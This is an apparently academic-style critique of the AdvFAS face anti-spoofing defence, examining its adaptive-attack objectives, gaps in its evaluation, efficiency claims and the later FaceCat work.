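An attacker should try to raise the product $f \cdot g$. The term $L_{\text{ens}}$ might do this, but the paper never defines it. Pang and colleagues used a very similar set of objectives for rectified confidence, including the logarithm of the product. Chen and colleagues probably adapted that term, and if so, two of their four attacks targeted the product.

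If no attack targeted the product $fg$ directly, the other attacks are imperfect substitutes. An attack on the weighted sum $f + \eta g$ moves in the same direction as an attack on the product only when $\eta = f/g$. For a spoof with $f = 0.9$ and $g = 0.3$, $\eta$ would have to be 3. If the attack raises $g$ to 0.6 while $f$ stays the same, $\eta$ would have to fall to 1.5, so a fixed $\eta$ can't match the product attack at both points.

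The meaning of $L_{\text{cor}}$ is also uncertain. For the adaptive test, the paper describes it as optimising the corrector's score directly, which makes sense for an attack. Elsewhere, the paper uses the same symbol for the training loss, which has $f$ as its target whenever the detector correctly rejects a spoof. The attacker needs a high $g$, but raising the training loss would push $g$ down until $f$ passed 1/2. For a spoof with $f = 0.4$, for example, the loss rises from 0.68 to 0.78 as $g$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

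The results also depend on how thorough the attacks were. Pang and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks for 500 steps from ten starting points and measured the smallest change that got past both scores. Chen and colleagues don't report the number of steps, the number of starting points or the budget for this test. Developers' attacks on their own defences have often turned out to be too weak, so the true adversarial accuracy of AdvFAS may be well below 50%.

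### Gaps in the evaluation

Chen and colleagues used C&W, DeepFool and AutoAttack to show that existing detectors are vulnerable, but they report no results for AdvFAS against any of the three. AutoAttack was more effective than PGD against HRFP. Chen and colleagues also don't show how well a version trained against PGD handles patches, or the reverse. Pang and colleagues tested against conditions missing from training, doubling the perturbation budget in one test and switching to an $L_2$ limit in another. Accuracy was 0.5 to 2.9 points higher with rectified confidence than with ordinary confidence, depending on the test and the type of adversarial training.

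The WMCA results also don't show how well the framework handles unfamiliar spoofs, because they come from a split in which every kind of spoof appears in training. *Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019), which introduced the dataset, also defines seven tests that each leave one kind of spoof out of training, but Chen and colleagues did not use them.

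An attacker might also target the matcher and the spoof detector with a single perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-Spoofing Models* explains that the two networks' gradients can conflict, and its attack includes a term to reduce the conflict. According to its introduction, spoof detectors catch many perturbations made only against face recognition, which is consistent with the ordinary detector's high accuracy on the 3D faces. AdvFAS caught fewer of those faces than the ordinary detector did, and its developers did not test it against a joint attack.

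The comparisons in the AdvFAS paper leave the value of the coupling uncertain. The rival defences are all forms of adversarial training, and most appear to have failed in training. The team did not compare AdvFAS with the arrangement it is meant to improve on, a spoof detector followed by a separate adversarial-input detector. The paper also gives no results for the detector or the corrector alone, so a reader can't tell whether multiplying their scores helps.

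The paper says that the shared backbone saves memory and computation but gives no measurements. The saving depends on where the network splits into two heads, which the paper doesn't specify. A small head, as in Pang and colleagues' design, could add about 1% to the size of a ResNet-18, while a second copy of the network's last group of layers would add about 8.4 million parameters, or 75%. Other work on face attacks does report such measurements. For example, *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports 4.46 billion operations for its detector and an ACER of 2.10% in a competition.

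### Independent tests and later work

Chen and colleagues published AdvFAS in the journal *Computer Vision and Image Understanding* in October 2023. As of late 2026, it appears to have no public code, independent replication or published critique. Pang and colleagues released their code for rectified confidence, and other researchers later found that the method brought no benefit at the budget used in training. That result doesn't transfer directly to spoof detection, but it is a reason to test AdvFAS the same way.

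Outside researchers have confirmed the problem that AdvFAS addresses. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) attacked publicly available spoof detectors on OULU-NPU with PGD, a white-box attack, and SimBA, a query-based black-box attack. The detectors were vulnerable to both, and the paper notes that there has been little work on the subject.

The closest thing to a successor is *FaceCat* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author and three others with AdvFAS. *FaceCat* drops the coupled scores and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from face images. It keeps this network fixed, combines the features from five of its blocks, and trains a small head to separate real faces from all kinds of attack. It also compares each image with short descriptions such as "a photo of a fake face". The paper cites AdvFAS but does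 not include it in the comparison.

FaceCat's evaluation fills some of the gaps. Its dataset has about 410,000 images and 28 types of attack, half of them adversarial, and the main results include APCER and BPCER. The team also tested blurred and compressed images and designed two tests that leave either all spoofs or all adversarial faces out of training. But the reported error rates are inconsistent. An APCER of 1.36% and a BPCER of 2.12% average 1.74%, while the paper gives the average error as 1.24% in one table and 1.36% in others.

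FaceCat also addresses a different threat, because its adversarial faces target the face recognition model ArcFace rather than FaceCat or any other spoof detector. They are altered photos from Labeled Faces in the Wild, so they resemble the 3D faces in the AdvFAS test more than they resemble the glasses. FaceCat's good results therefore don't show whether it would resist an attacker who used its gradients, and they provide no evidence about the coupled scores.
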